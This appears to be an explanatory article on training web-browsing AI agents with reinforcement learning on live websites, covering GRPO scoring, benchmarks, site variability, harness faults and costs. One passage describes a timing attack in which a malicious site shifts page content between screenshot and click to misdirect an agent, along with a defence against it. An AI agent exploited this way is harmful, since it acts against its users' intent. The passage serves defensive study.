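# Reinforcement learning for web agents on live websites: why it is hard, what it costs and what the alternatives offer

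## What is a web agent, and what does it mean to train one by trial and error?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. A person gives it an instruction, and it opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and reads the results until it has found an answer or changed something on a site. The model is either a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. These models learn mostly from existing text and images, so developers usually have to add browsing skills.

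Reinforcement learning is one way to add it. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, where attempts are quick and a computer can check the result. Real websites are slow, they rarely confirm that a task is done, and their owners can change them or block automated visitors at any time. Developers can instead build copies of websites for the model to practise on, show it recorded demonstrations, or organise its reasoning better without training it.

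### One shopping task, step by step

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on live websites. One task they document is to find the cheapest black leather sofa that seats at least three people and has a rating of four stars or more, and put it in the cart.

An attempt starts with an instruction and a web address. Software called the harness connects the model to the browser. It sends the model a screenshot of the page and a few lines of text giving the address, the open tabs and what the previous action did. The model writes out some reasoning and then one or more commands. It can click a search box, type a query and press Enter in a single step, which saves two round trips. The harness executes the commands and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats.

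In the two shopping runs that Yang and colleagues illustrate, one for a sofa and one for a pair of clogs, the agent tried filters or sorting controls that had no useful effect, then switched to opening products directly. When a product did not meet the requirements, it went back to the results page. It also had to keep track of all the requirements from page to page, since a cheap black leather sofa is still wrong if it has two seats.

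Agents differ in what they receive at each step. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers three versions of a page: the screenshot, the full HTML, and the accessibility tree, a compact outline that keeps each element's role, text and properties. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses only HTML text. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around each clickable element in the screenshot, so that the model can name a number instead of estimating a position. Each choice has a drawback. One page of HTML can fill thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A screenshot is more compact, but it may not show whether a click landed in the intended field.

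The list of possible actions is short. Yang et al. provide 13: click, hover, drag, type text, press keys, scroll, go to an address, go back, wait, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, and "done". The list in He et al. has seven, one of which leaves the current site for a search engine.

An attempt ends when the agent issues "done" with a final answer, when it runs out of steps, or when the browser or the site fails. Yang and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps for most of the training and 30 for the rest. An agent can give a final answer and still fail. In another of their runs, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to a given zip code. It searched for "dentist", opened the rating filter, ticked five stars and reported a name, in four steps. The attempt counted as a failure because the site had been searching around a different town.

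### The basic terms

The model acts as a *policy*, which means it takes the history of the attempt so far and assigns probabilities to possible next actions. Because its choices are probabilistic, the same policy can take different routes through the same task, and trial-and-error learning depends on that variety. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first page to the final answer or the step limit. A *trajectory* is the record of that attempt, with observations, reasoning and actions in order.

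The *reward* is the number that scores the rollout. Wei and colleagues use 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Yang and colleagues also use −1 for attempts that end because the model keeps writing commands the harness cannot read. Finer grading is possible where the trainer knows the right answer. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop that scores each purchase by the share of requirements it meets, and lowers the score if the product is of the wrong type. A request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars has four requirements, so sneakers that meet all of them except the colour score 3/4.

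*Partial observability* means that the agent sees only part of what determines the outcome. The full state of a shop includes its stock records, the contents of the cart and whatever the site has stored about the visitor, while a screenshot shows only the visible part of one page. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes shopping as a partially observable Markov decision process, where the next state depends on the current state and the action, but the agent must choose its action from incomplete observations.

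An agent in this position needs a memory. Yang and colleagues keep all of the model's earlier written reasoning in its input, but only the latest screenshot. When they trained a version without the earlier reasoning, the success rate on one set of live-website tasks fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, the largest drop in their tests of what the model should retain.

### Three ways to get a better agent

The first way to train an agent is by imitation. Someone collects trajectories in which a person or a stronger model completed the task correctly. *Supervised fine-tuning* then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each demonstrated action more probable given the history before it. The training signal is dense because every step comes with a right answer. But the model trains only on situations the demonstrator encountered, and its own mistakes may lead it into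 situations it hasn't trained on.

The second is to reinforce successful attempts. In *online reinforcement learning*, the current model produces rollouts, the trainer scores them and updates the weights, and the updated model produces the next batch. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version on live websites, training the model to repeat its successful rollouts and discarding the failures. Other algorithms also make the actions the model took in failed rollouts less likely.

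The third is to leave the weights unchanged and structure the model's reasoning while it works. The original WebVoyager agent was an off-the-shelf GPT-4 model instructed to write a thought before each action. Its input included all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the three most recent observations. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes a more elaborate agent that builds a memory from experience and simulates actions. A stored memory can carry lessons from one task to the next, even though the model itself doesn't change.

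These routes can be combined, and the first two usually are. Wei and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that completed 8.5% of their test tasks. Imitation raised that to 20.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 44.8%. The imitation stage is a *warm start*. Without it, a model may succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to have much successful behavior to reinforce.

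### How a score changes the model

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model nearly always finds the sofa, another success is no news; if it nearly always fails, a success is worth studying. Older methods often train a second network to predict how well the model should do. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, drops that network. The trainer runs the same task several times and compares each rollout with the group:

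A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group. The result, A_i, is the *advantage*.

Suppose the model attempts the sofa task eight times and succeeds four times. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

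With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The success gets about +2.65 and each failure only −0.38, so a rare success affects training much more than any single failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. Yang and colleagues, who run each task five times rather than eight, discard such groups and keep sampling until they have 48 with mixed results. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the model sometimes completes.

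GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout, across all steps and including its reasoning. If the advantage is +1, the update makes all of those tokens more probable in the situations where they occurred, and if it is −1, less probable. The algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the model. In Yang and colleagues' settings, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

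This method is crude because every step in a rollout gets the same score. If a successful rollout wasted three clicks on a broken filter, those clicks get the same +1 as the click that found the sofa. If a failed rollout did everything right until it overlooked the star rating, its good steps get −1 along with the bad one. The method relies on useful actions appearing more often in successes than in failures over many rollouts. That is a serious problem for web agents when rollouts are long and the scoring can be wrong.

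How much weight to give a long rollout is also a design choice. Wei and colleagues divide each rollout's contribution by its number of actions, so each action in a 20-step rollout counts half as much as one in a 10-step rollout. Yang and colleagues don't, arguing that this division weakens the signal from harder tasks, which take more steps.

### Simulated sites, self-hosted copies and live websites

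An agent can practise on three kinds of site, which differ mainly in who controls them. A *simulated site* is written by researchers for this purpose and is usually much simpler than a real one. WebShop, for example, has over a million real products but only four types of page. A *self-hosted copy* is a working website on the researchers' own machines. WebArena's copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, runs the actual GitLab software with data imported from the real site, and a script can reset it to the same starting state. A *live website* is the real public site. Researchers cannot reset it, and a shop's front page may show different products on each visit, as Bai and colleagues point out.

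Control of the site also affects how the trainer learns whether the agent succeeded. On a self-hosted copy, a program can check the site's database for the order. Outsiders can't do this with a real shop, so on live sites the trainer generally relies on a judge, a second model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. However, live sites offer more variety. WebArena has four main websites plus a few tools such as a map, whereas the training tasks in WebGym span 127,645 websites.

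Researchers had good reasons to begin with controlled sites. In 2018, Liu, Guu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, worked mostly with toy pages of 160 by 210 pixels. For a harder test, they used the flight search form of Alaska Airlines, but replaced the airline's server with a small script and fixed the date at March 1, 2017. Even then, an agent acting at random had a chance of less than 1 in 10^20 of earning any reward, so learning was already difficult without the site changing. In 2022, WebShop made experiments repeatable with a search engine that always returned the same results for the same query, and its rewards needed no human grader. Zhou and colleagues made WebArena more realistic in 2023 but still avoided live sites, arguing that CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots) and unpredictable changes in content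 would prevent fair comparisons between systems over time. That reasoning still applies, and *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026) again uses self-hosted software, now with 20 applications. The best agents complete 62.3% of its tasks.

### The benchmarks

Most of the web agent results discussed below come from five sets of test tasks. The first set uses self-hosted copies of websites, and the other four use live ones.

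- WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced, refined and without the tasks that span several sites. Programmed rules check the outcome. Wei and colleagues train on the 647 WebArena tasks left over.
- WebVoyager, which shares its name with He and colleagues' agent, has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. It is the easiest of the live sets. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that an agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample.
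- Online-Mind2Web is Xue and colleagues' replacement: 300 tasks on 136 websites, graded by how many steps a person needs, with 11 or more counting as hard. The same search-only agent solved 22% of a sample.
- DeepShop has 150 shopping requests that combine product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every kind of requirement in the request.
- Odysseys, by Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), has 200 long tasks that run across several websites, many of them composed from people's real browsing histories. Each task has a checklist averaging 6.1 items, and a perfect score requires all of them. The best model in the April 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, managed that on 44.5% of tasks.

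Scores on tasks that use live websites become outdated because the websites change while the tasks stay the same. Other researchers had removed infeasible tasks from WebVoyager and updated those with outdated information, producing a version with 595 tasks. Yang and colleagues use this version and warn that changes in the websites may distort comparisons with older results.

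## Why does the same action on a live website give different results, and what does that do to learning?

Changes to websites make old benchmark scores hard to compare with new ones, and they also interfere with training. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the results of rollouts. If two rollouts take the same actions and only one succeeds, the website caused the difference, but the algorithm treats the difference as a result of the model's behavior.

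Live websites are *non-deterministic*, meaning that the same action on what looks like the same page can lead to different results. They are also *non-stationary*, meaning that their behaviour changes over days and months.

### Four sources of variation

Some of the variation is deliberate. Bai and colleagues note that when a shop's front page changes from visit to visit, the same sequence of actions can have very different outcomes. Site owners also run A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page and compare the results. The price filter may be at the side of the page in one rollout and behind a button in the next. Many sites also adapt to the visitor's location. In the failed dentist search that Yang and colleagues document, the agent searched in the wrong town, Quincy, Washington. Quincy has large Microsoft data centres and several of the researchers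 work at Microsoft, so the site probably took the location from the browser's network address. The agent should have entered the zip code, but the same four steps run from a data centre elsewhere would probably have led to different dentists.

Pages also change while the model is choosing an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The agent takes a screenshot of the loaded page and the model picks a place to click, which can take seconds. In the meantime, an advertisement loads and covers part of the target, so the click lands on the advertisement and the browser goes to the advertiser's page. The same click would have worked if the model had answered a little faster.

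Jiang and colleagues treat this as a security weakness, since a malicious site could time such changes on purpose, and found it widespread among the ten open-source agents they tested. The same thing happens unintentionally on ordinary sites, where a price can refresh between the screenshot and the click on "buy", or a one-time code can expire. Browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page while the model chooses an action. The researchers partly address the problem by recording changes to the page while the model is working, checking them just before the action, and cancelling the action if something relevant has changed. This shortens the risky interval from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

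Over weeks and months, owners redesign their pages and update the content. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that website changes had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks outdated nearly three years after that benchmark appeared. Tasks can also go out of date much faster. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) used 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark of questions about live websites released in July 2026. By early September, the reference answers to 13 of them either no longer matched the website or defined the requested quantity differently. Redesigns also affect what an agent has learned to do. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on different versions of the same websites, found that agents can be brittle when an interface changes and that such changes can invalidate recorded trajectories.

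Often the website blocks the agent or fails to load. In the *WebHarbor* tests, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the websites for 16 of Han's 100 tasks were unreachable from the network Han used. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web, made without the commercial browser service they used for their official scores. They attributed 51 to access and environment problems, such as CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load, and only 27 to the model's reasoning or knowledge. Some of these problems are temporary, so one rollout may hit a connection failure that the next one avoids. Cookie banners and subscription prompts are less serious, but they cover part of the page until the agent closes them, which uses up steps.

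### Why a live site cannot be reset

A trainer has to reset the website to give every rollout the same start. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built replicas of 11 popular websites and had to keep constant the interface, the dates and time zones, and all the data, including prices and availability. On a live website, the owner controls all of these, while the trainer controls only the browser.

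Agents also change the site, as Garg and colleagues point out. Suppose the task is to book a table for seven o'clock and the restaurant has one left. The first rollout that succeeds makes the task impossible for the others, however well they do. Separate browsers don't solve this. *AMBER* (2026), which trains agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites, gives each rollout its own browser session so that cookies don't leak between them. It also gives each rollout its own copy of the website, because some tasks make lasting changes to it, but nobody can do that with a real restaurant's booking system.

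GRPO compares the episodes in a group with one another, so they should all begin from the same initial state, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes. In mathematics this is easy, because the initial state is text that the trainer can repeat exactly. The paper applied GRPO to classical control problems, where each reset produces a somewhat different start, and suggests that differences within a group may then depend more on the states each episode visited than on how well the policy acted. *GR2PO* (2026) drops the same-state requirement for robot control, but in tasks that give a reward at every moment, whereas a web agent usually gets one reward, at the end.

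On a live website, the members of a group share an instruction and a web address, but anything else they share depends on the site.

### What a block does to the comparison

Suppose that in eight rollouts of the sofa task, four take a correct route, but the shop's bot detection blocks two of those before they can put the sofa in the cart. The trainer scores the two blocked rollouts 0, like any others that didn't finish. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and every other rollout gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

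The two blocked rollouts took the right actions until the site stopped them. The update penalizes them as much as the four that viewed the wrong sofa, so it makes those right actions less probable.

Excluding the blocked rollouts leaves six, with two successes. The mean is then 0.333 and the standard deviation 0.471, so the successes get +1.41 and the failures −0.71. It is also possible to exclude the blocked rollouts from the update but still count their zeros in the group's mean, which gives a fourth set of numbers:

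| Treatment | Correct and finished (2) | Correct but blocked (2) | Wrong (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks occur | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Blocks count as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Blocked rollouts left out entirely | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |
| Blocked rollouts left out of the update only | +1.73 | no update | −0.58 |

How much the blocks in the second row harm learning depends on whether the blocked rollouts used the same actions as the successful ones. If all four correct rollouts used the same actions, those actions still get a positive total of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, compared with +4 without the blocks. Training still reinforces them, but less strongly. If the two blocked rollouts used a different route that was just as good, this group only penalizes that route.

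The effect is most extreme on tasks the model has already mastered. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) works through a group of eight correct rollouts where the grader wrongly fails one. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, and the other seven get +0.35 each. Without the error, all the rewards would have been identical and the model would have learned nothing from the group, so anything it does learn comes from the grader's mistake. If each correct rollout has a 10% chance of being wrongly failed, 57% of such groups contain a spurious difference in reward, and at 5%, 34% do. In Sakib's training runs with a 10% error rate, 55.8% of the all-correct groups had one. By the same formula, 41% of all-correct groups of five, the size Yang and colleagues use, would have one at that error rate.

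### Random failures, shared failures and drift

Random grading errors partly cancel out. Sakib shows that if correct rollouts are randomly marked as failures with probability q, the average update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − q. The proof covers a version of the method that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation; with the division, the average update can shift. Sakib also trained a small model to handle customer requests in a simulated office, using 13 software tools. With 10% of correct results marked as failures during training, the model completed 88.0% of error-free test tasks, against 89.9% for a model trained without errors. This was one small model in one simulator, but it suggests that training can still work despite a fair amount of purely random misgrading.

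Live websites are harder because failures there often depend on what the agent does. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for web agents, describes a task about care insurance in the Japanese city of Toyonaka in which the agent got stuck on a blocked page of search results. Searching again with the same search engine didn't help, but going directly to the city's official website did. A penalty for searching again would teach the model something useful here. But suppose an agent that opens many product pages to check details is more likely to trigger bot detection. Penalties would then teach it to check less, and more rollouts wouldn't correct this because careful behaviour is blocked more often in every batch.

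If the shop blocks all eight rollouts, they all score 0 and the group has no contrast to learn from. This wastes computing time but doesn't penalise correct behaviour. Yang and colleagues use a filter to discard such groups, but it misses partial blocks, as when a site lets the first few visits through and then starts refusing. That group has mixed rewards, so it stays in, even if the rewards differ mostly because of the order in which the rollouts reached the site.

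A trainer who controls the source of the noise can make rollouts share the same failures. Sakib did this in the simulated office by giving every rollout in a group the same schedule of tool faults. The model trained this way succeeded in 66.8% of test attempts with faults, compared with 61.8% when each rollout had its own schedule. However, the result missed the criterion Sakib had registered in advance for success over the whole course of training. The average gain was large enough, but the criterion also required a gain in each of the three pairs of runs, and one pair showed none. Another drawback was that all rollouts got the same reward in just over half of the groups, compared with about 13% of groups with separate schedules. A trainer can't make rollouts share failures this way on real websites, because there is no way to make a shop repeat the same connection failure for eight visitors.

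The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much rewards can depend on luck. With faults in a quarter of the eligible tool calls, the fault schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variation in rewards at the start of training, and 44% to 53% at the end. The share presumably rose because the model made fewer mistakes of its own. Nobody can run this measurement on a live website, since it requires replaying the same faults.

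More rollouts reduce the error from random noise, but not the error from drift. If the true success rate on a task is 50%, an estimate from 8 rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and one from 32 rollouts has half that. But if a redesign next month cuts the success rate to 30%, a thousand rollouts from this month would still give an estimate close to 50%. Collecting more rollouts also takes longer, which gives the site more time to change.

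GRPO is partly protected against slow drift, because the rollouts in a group usually run close together in time and a redesign tends to affect all of them. The redesign does harm later, because the model has learned where a button used to be, and the trainer then needs new rollouts from the current site.

### How OpenWebRL handles failures

Yang and colleagues built a browser environment for OpenWebRL that tries to separate website failures from the model's mistakes. Each rollout runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with its own browser and one processor, and 80 to 100 sandboxes run at once during training. A crash, memory leak or leftover cookie in one sandbox can't affect another. But the sandboxes don't isolate the website itself, which still keeps its own records and may detect that dozens of visitors are arriving from the same data centre.

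If the first page fails to load, the environment retries several times, which gets past many connection errors and some short-lived bot detection. Retries don't help when a site blocks every attempt. They are also riskier once the agent has begun to change things. One of the faults Sakib simulates is an action that succeeds even though the tool reports a timeout. On a real shopping site, retrying after this fault could put two sofas in the cart.

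The environment has separate time limits for starting up, acting on a page and taking a screenshot, so that one stuck operation doesn't hold up everything else. A request to the browser can take up to 45 seconds, a response from the model up to 30 seconds and a whole rollout up to 10 minutes. But a rollout can run out of time because the agent acted badly or because the website was slow, and the timeout alone doesn't show which.

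For that reason the environment also records why each rollout ended, such as completion, too many steps, unreadable commands, a browser error, a sandbox failure or a failure to start. It also stores diagnostic data such as response times and memory use. These records help the researchers find out whether a low reward came from the model or from something else. Some cases remain ambiguous. A CAPTCHA page can load normally, so the software may record no error, and a rollout that spends its remaining steps there can look like one where the model got lost.

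A judge can catch some of these cases. *Weblica* (2026) gives its judge three possible verdicts: correct, incorrect and "website failure", which covers timeouts, blank pages, server errors, CAPTCHAs and buttons that never respond. If the agent made a fundamental mistake before the fault occurred, the judge must choose "incorrect". That rule is sensible, but it requires the judge to decide whether the agent had already made such a mistake. This can be hard, as in the Toyonaka case, where the site caused the block but the agent could still have avoided it.

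Recording why a rollout failed doesn't by itself change its reward. Yang and colleagues give a rollout that ends in an environment error a judge score of 0. Rollouts with infrastructure failures can also be marked for removal, so that they don't contribute to the update. They don't make clear whether the zeros from these rollouts still count towards the group's mean, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table above.

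Removing too many rollouts can also harm training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training for programming agents, cites mixed reports on this. One team saw training collapse when it left out rollouts that had been cut short. Another warned that leaving out rollouts stuck in a loop removes useful negative feedback. A third excluded rollouts but also gave hints for recovery, and trained successfully. A web agent that keeps clicking on a dead page might never get a penalty for it if the trainer excludes every such rollout as a website failure.

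Network errors at the start of a rollout can also put a website on a list of sites to avoid. Bai and colleagues keep a similar list, which they update during training. This prevents many wasted attempts, and training on thousands of websites would probably be impractical without it. But the remaining websites tolerate automated visitors and load reliably, so the model gets less practice with difficult ones. If 38% of the tasks people care about are on sites that block the trainer, then training on the other 62% prepares the model for a different mix of sites from the one its users visit.

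The bias begins before the first rollout, because Yang and colleagues also filter out tasks on rarely used or unstable websites when they assemble the training set. A site may block an agent running in a data centre but allow the same agent running in somebody's browser at home, so the list of blocked sites partly depends on the trainer's own network.

The remaining measure is to give the model a short message about the effect of each action. The environment compares the browser's state before and after the action and adds the message to the next observation. It might report that a click caused no visible navigation, that a scroll didn't move the page, or that a text field contains "New York, NY" although the agent typed something else. A single screenshot may not show any of this. Yang and colleagues trained a version without these messages, and its success rate was 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager,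 8.0 points lower on Online-Mind2Web and 6.6 points lower on DeepShop.

The agent can see from the messages that something went wrong, but they can't get it past a block. In the tests of Yang and colleagues, the share of steps where the model's written reasoning mentioned an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a denied request, did rise during training, from 14.2% to 23.7%.

### When the decision is right and the click is wrong

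Some failures that look like bad luck or poor reasoning come from the harness. Han's WebFovea agent took second place in a 2026 competition on live websites, and Han's account of building it is mostly a list of such faults. Han divides each step into four stages, and a fault at any of them can make a good decision fail. The harness has to interpret the model's reply, carry out the action on the page, report the effect correctly, and show the model what it needs for the next decision.

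The most damaging fault put clicks in the wrong place. The harness sent a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, but the service running the model shrank it to about 1,440 pixels before passing it to the model. The model gave positions on the smaller image, and the harness applied them to the full-size page, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. None of 1,312 clicks reached the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. After the correction, the agent clicked within 1 to 5 pixels of three test targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. With this fix and some smaller ones, the agent succeeded 20 times on 24 tasks, compared with 8 before.

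In the trajectories, the uncorrected agent seemed unable to find buttons. Han did not train the model, but in reinforcement learning such a fault would affect every rollout in every group. On tasks that need a precise click, all the rollouts would fail and the model would learn nothing. On other tasks, training might reward the model for aiming too far to the right and too low, a habit that would become harmful once someone fixed the software.

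Other faults affected only certain parts of a page. Standard dropdown menus open outside the area the screenshot captures, and in one task the model clicked the same menu nine times before it stopped trying. Some pages embed a chart or document from another site, and ordinary clicks inside these frames had no effect. According to its instructions, the model could submit a search by ending its text with a line break, but the harness never pressed Enter, which affected 22% of the model's typing actions. In 4.9% of the attempts, the model's replies included stray formatting codes, which the harness typed into search boxes. Of the 13 such attempts that Han could score, 12 failed.

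Across four submissions to the competition, all using Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100. Each submission combined several changes and ran only once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one change. About 7 of the first 10 points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Still, a 26-point gain with the same model suggests that a large share of its earlier failures had little to do with its judgement.

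Han's results also complicate the case for text feedback. At first, the harness checked only the main page for changes, so it reported "no detectable change" after a click that had worked inside an embedded frame, and the model abandoned the right approach. When Han added accurate messages to ten tasks where the agent was repeating useless actions, it still failed all ten in the same total number of steps. The model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning but repeated the actions. Han responded by making the harness enforce limits on some actions. By contrast, the model of Yang and colleagues received such messages throughout its training and did worse when trained without them. Models may need to train with these messages before they act on them, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

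## What does practice on live websites cost in time, money and harm?

Han's agent lost points in the competition partly because it ran out of time. Slow websites also cost money in training, because expensive processors can sit idle while pages load.

### What happens in one training iteration

Each iteration begins by collecting rollouts. For every action, a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, then an ordinary processor (CPU) runs the browser, which includes waiting for the page and taking the screenshot. The judge scores each finished rollout. Once enough rollouts are scored, the trainer updates the weights and copies them to the GPUs that will run the model in the next batch.

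Collecting rollouts on visual web tasks typically takes far longer than updating the model's weights, according to Bai and colleagues, who timed the collection stage separately. Their WebGym system used 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs, 128 CPUs and 256 browsers to collect 1,800 rollouts in about 30 minutes. The rollouts averaged 13.2 actions, so the system completed about 13 actions per second. If all 256 browsers were busy throughout, each completed an action about every 19 seconds. Part of that time went to waiting in a queue for the GPUs, which had become the bottleneck at that point.

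### Why the slowest browser holds up the rest

The simplest way to run many browsers is in lockstep. The system waits until every browser has loaded its page, then sends all the screenshots to the GPUs together. If four browsers need 3, 4, 5 and 20 seconds to load their pages, each is occupied for 20 seconds, so 32 seconds of work take up 80 seconds of browser time.

The waste grows with the number of browsers. If one page in a hundred stalls until it times out, a batch of 256 browsers will contain at least one stalled page 92% of the time, so nearly every action will take as long as the timeout.

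Bai and colleagues compared a lockstep system, in which browsers wait for one another, with their own, which lets each browser continue as soon as it is ready. With 64 CPUs, the lockstep system took 264 minutes to collect 1,800 rollouts and theirs took 48.6 minutes. Both occupied 24 GPUs throughout, so the lockstep system used about 106 GPU hours and theirs used about 19.

Some systems wait only at the end of each rollout, but rollouts also differ a lot in length. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AsyncWebRL* that failed rollouts averaged 12.5 actions and successful ones 5.1. Dropping the slowest rollouts to save time would therefore remove mostly failures and make the model look better than it is.

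WebGym still alternated between collecting rollouts and updating the model. The GPUs ran short of work while the last rollouts finished, and after each update the system had to restart hundreds of browser sessions. AsyncWebRL also removes this wait by using *asynchronous training*, in which browsers run continuously, a new rollout starts as soon as an old one ends, and new weights are loaded while rollouts are still in progress. It produced about 3,100 rollouts per hour, compared with 1,050 to 1,300 for WebGym, although part of the gain came from smaller engineering improvements.

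Screenshots from hundreds of simultaneous rollouts, each with tens of high-resolution images, overfill the memory that the parts of the system share. The overflow goes to disk, which is slow enough to cancel the gain. AsyncWebRL keeps the images out of shared memory and passes short references to them instead.

The largest recent example is MolmoWeb 2, a family of web agents with up to 27 billion parameters from the research institute Ai2 (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*). The agents practised on 20,000 live-web tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge, according to a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers (*MolmoWeb 2*, 2026). A French summary of the announcement says asynchronous training made each training step roughly three times faster (Le Fil IA, 2026, *MolmoWeb 2*). That is close to AsyncWebRL's speed-up of 2.4 to 2.9 times.

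Making each step three times faster doesn't necessarily make training three times cheaper. The asynchronous version may need more steps to reach the same quality, because the model is learning from slightly outdated rollouts. If it needs 20% more, the gain falls to 2.5 times.

### What it costs to learn from an older policy

In asynchronous training, the model has usually changed by the time the trainer uses a rollout. One rollout can contain actions from several versions of the model. The trainer therefore has to improve the current model using the behaviour of older versions.

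The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older model that generated it. If the older model gave a token a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 40%, the token counts twice as much.

This correction conflicts with the limit on how far one batch can move the model. Yang and colleagues, for example, set that limit at 28% for tokens with a positive advantage. Suppose a token had a probability of 20% when the older model wrote it and 30% at the start of the current update, which has since raised it to 33%. The ratio is 33/20 = 1.65, so the token is over the limit and contributes nothing, even though the current update has raised its probability by only a tenth.

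AsyncWebRL splits the ratio in two:

now / when written = (start of update / when written) × (now / start of update)

In the example, 1.65 = 1.5 × 1.1. The limit applies only to the 1.1, so the token still contributes, and the 1.5 remains as a correction for age. Applying the limit this way roughly halved how often it took effect. The researchers also allowed rollouts to be at most two updates old, and the average age stayed near 1.5 updates.

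To estimate the remaining loss in performance from asynchronous training, AsyncWebRL trained a model asynchronously to repeat its own successes, which is close to WebGym's original method. The model completed 39.3% of the test tasks, compared with 42.9% for WebGym. The paper attributes the 3.6-point gap to the correction for older rollouts. That is plausible, but each score comes from a single run, and with 1,167 test tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points from chance in the test results alone. The full version of AsyncWebRL, which also learns from failures, reached 45.4%, so asynchronous training did not prevent a better overall result than WebGym's.

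Training may work with rollouts much older than that. In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's age from a second source of error. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, and importance sampling doesn't remove this error. Their system, in which the probabilities match exactly, trained stably for 20,000 updates, learned from tool-use rollouts that were 64 updates old, and ran 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training. The tasks didn't involve live websites, so it is unclear whether web agents could learn from such old rollouts.

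### A budget for one training run

In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues report that the main run took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Its 90 iterations involved about 54,000 rollouts and 43,200 calls to the judge. The calls cost about $545.50, or 1.3 cents each. There were fewer calls than rollouts because the software scores a rollout 0 without calling the judge if the agent never submits a final answer.

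| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 GPUs | 300 hours | $5 per hour (assumed) | $1,500 |
| Judge | 43,200 calls | 1.3 cents per call | $545.50 |
| Browsers | 3,000 hours | $0.10 per hour (assumed) | $300 |
| Total | | | about $2,350 |

The two hourly prices are round numbers for illustration, not quotes from a provider. Each extra dollar per GPU hour adds $300 to the total, and each extra cent per browser hour adds $30.

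The number of browser hours is also an estimate, which assumes ten actions per rollout and 20 seconds per action, in line with the WebGym timings. If every rollout ran to its ten-minute limit, the total would be 9,000 hours and the browsers would cost $900. Yang and colleagues ran the training browsers in their own sandboxes, so they didn't pay hosted-browser prices.

On these assumptions, a rollout costs a little over 4 cents, but most rollouts never contribute to an update. Each iteration needs 48 groups of five rollouts with mixed rewards, or 240 rollouts, while the reported totals work out to 600 per iteration. Most of the other 360 presumably belonged to groups where all five rollouts got the same reward. The cost per rollout that the model learns from is therefore about 11 cents.

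A university group could afford a single run at this price, but there are several other costs. After the main run of 90 iterations, Yang and colleagues trained for 50 more with a limit of 30 actions. The 300 GPU hours are for the main run, so the longer rollouts probably took additional GPU time.

Collecting the 412 demonstrations for the warm start also added to the cost. The researchers had a model with 235 billion parameters attempt 15,601 tasks four times each. This produced about 62,400 rollouts, more than the reinforcement learning run itself, and GPT-4.1 had to judge each one. At 1.3 cents per verdict, the judging alone would cost about $800.

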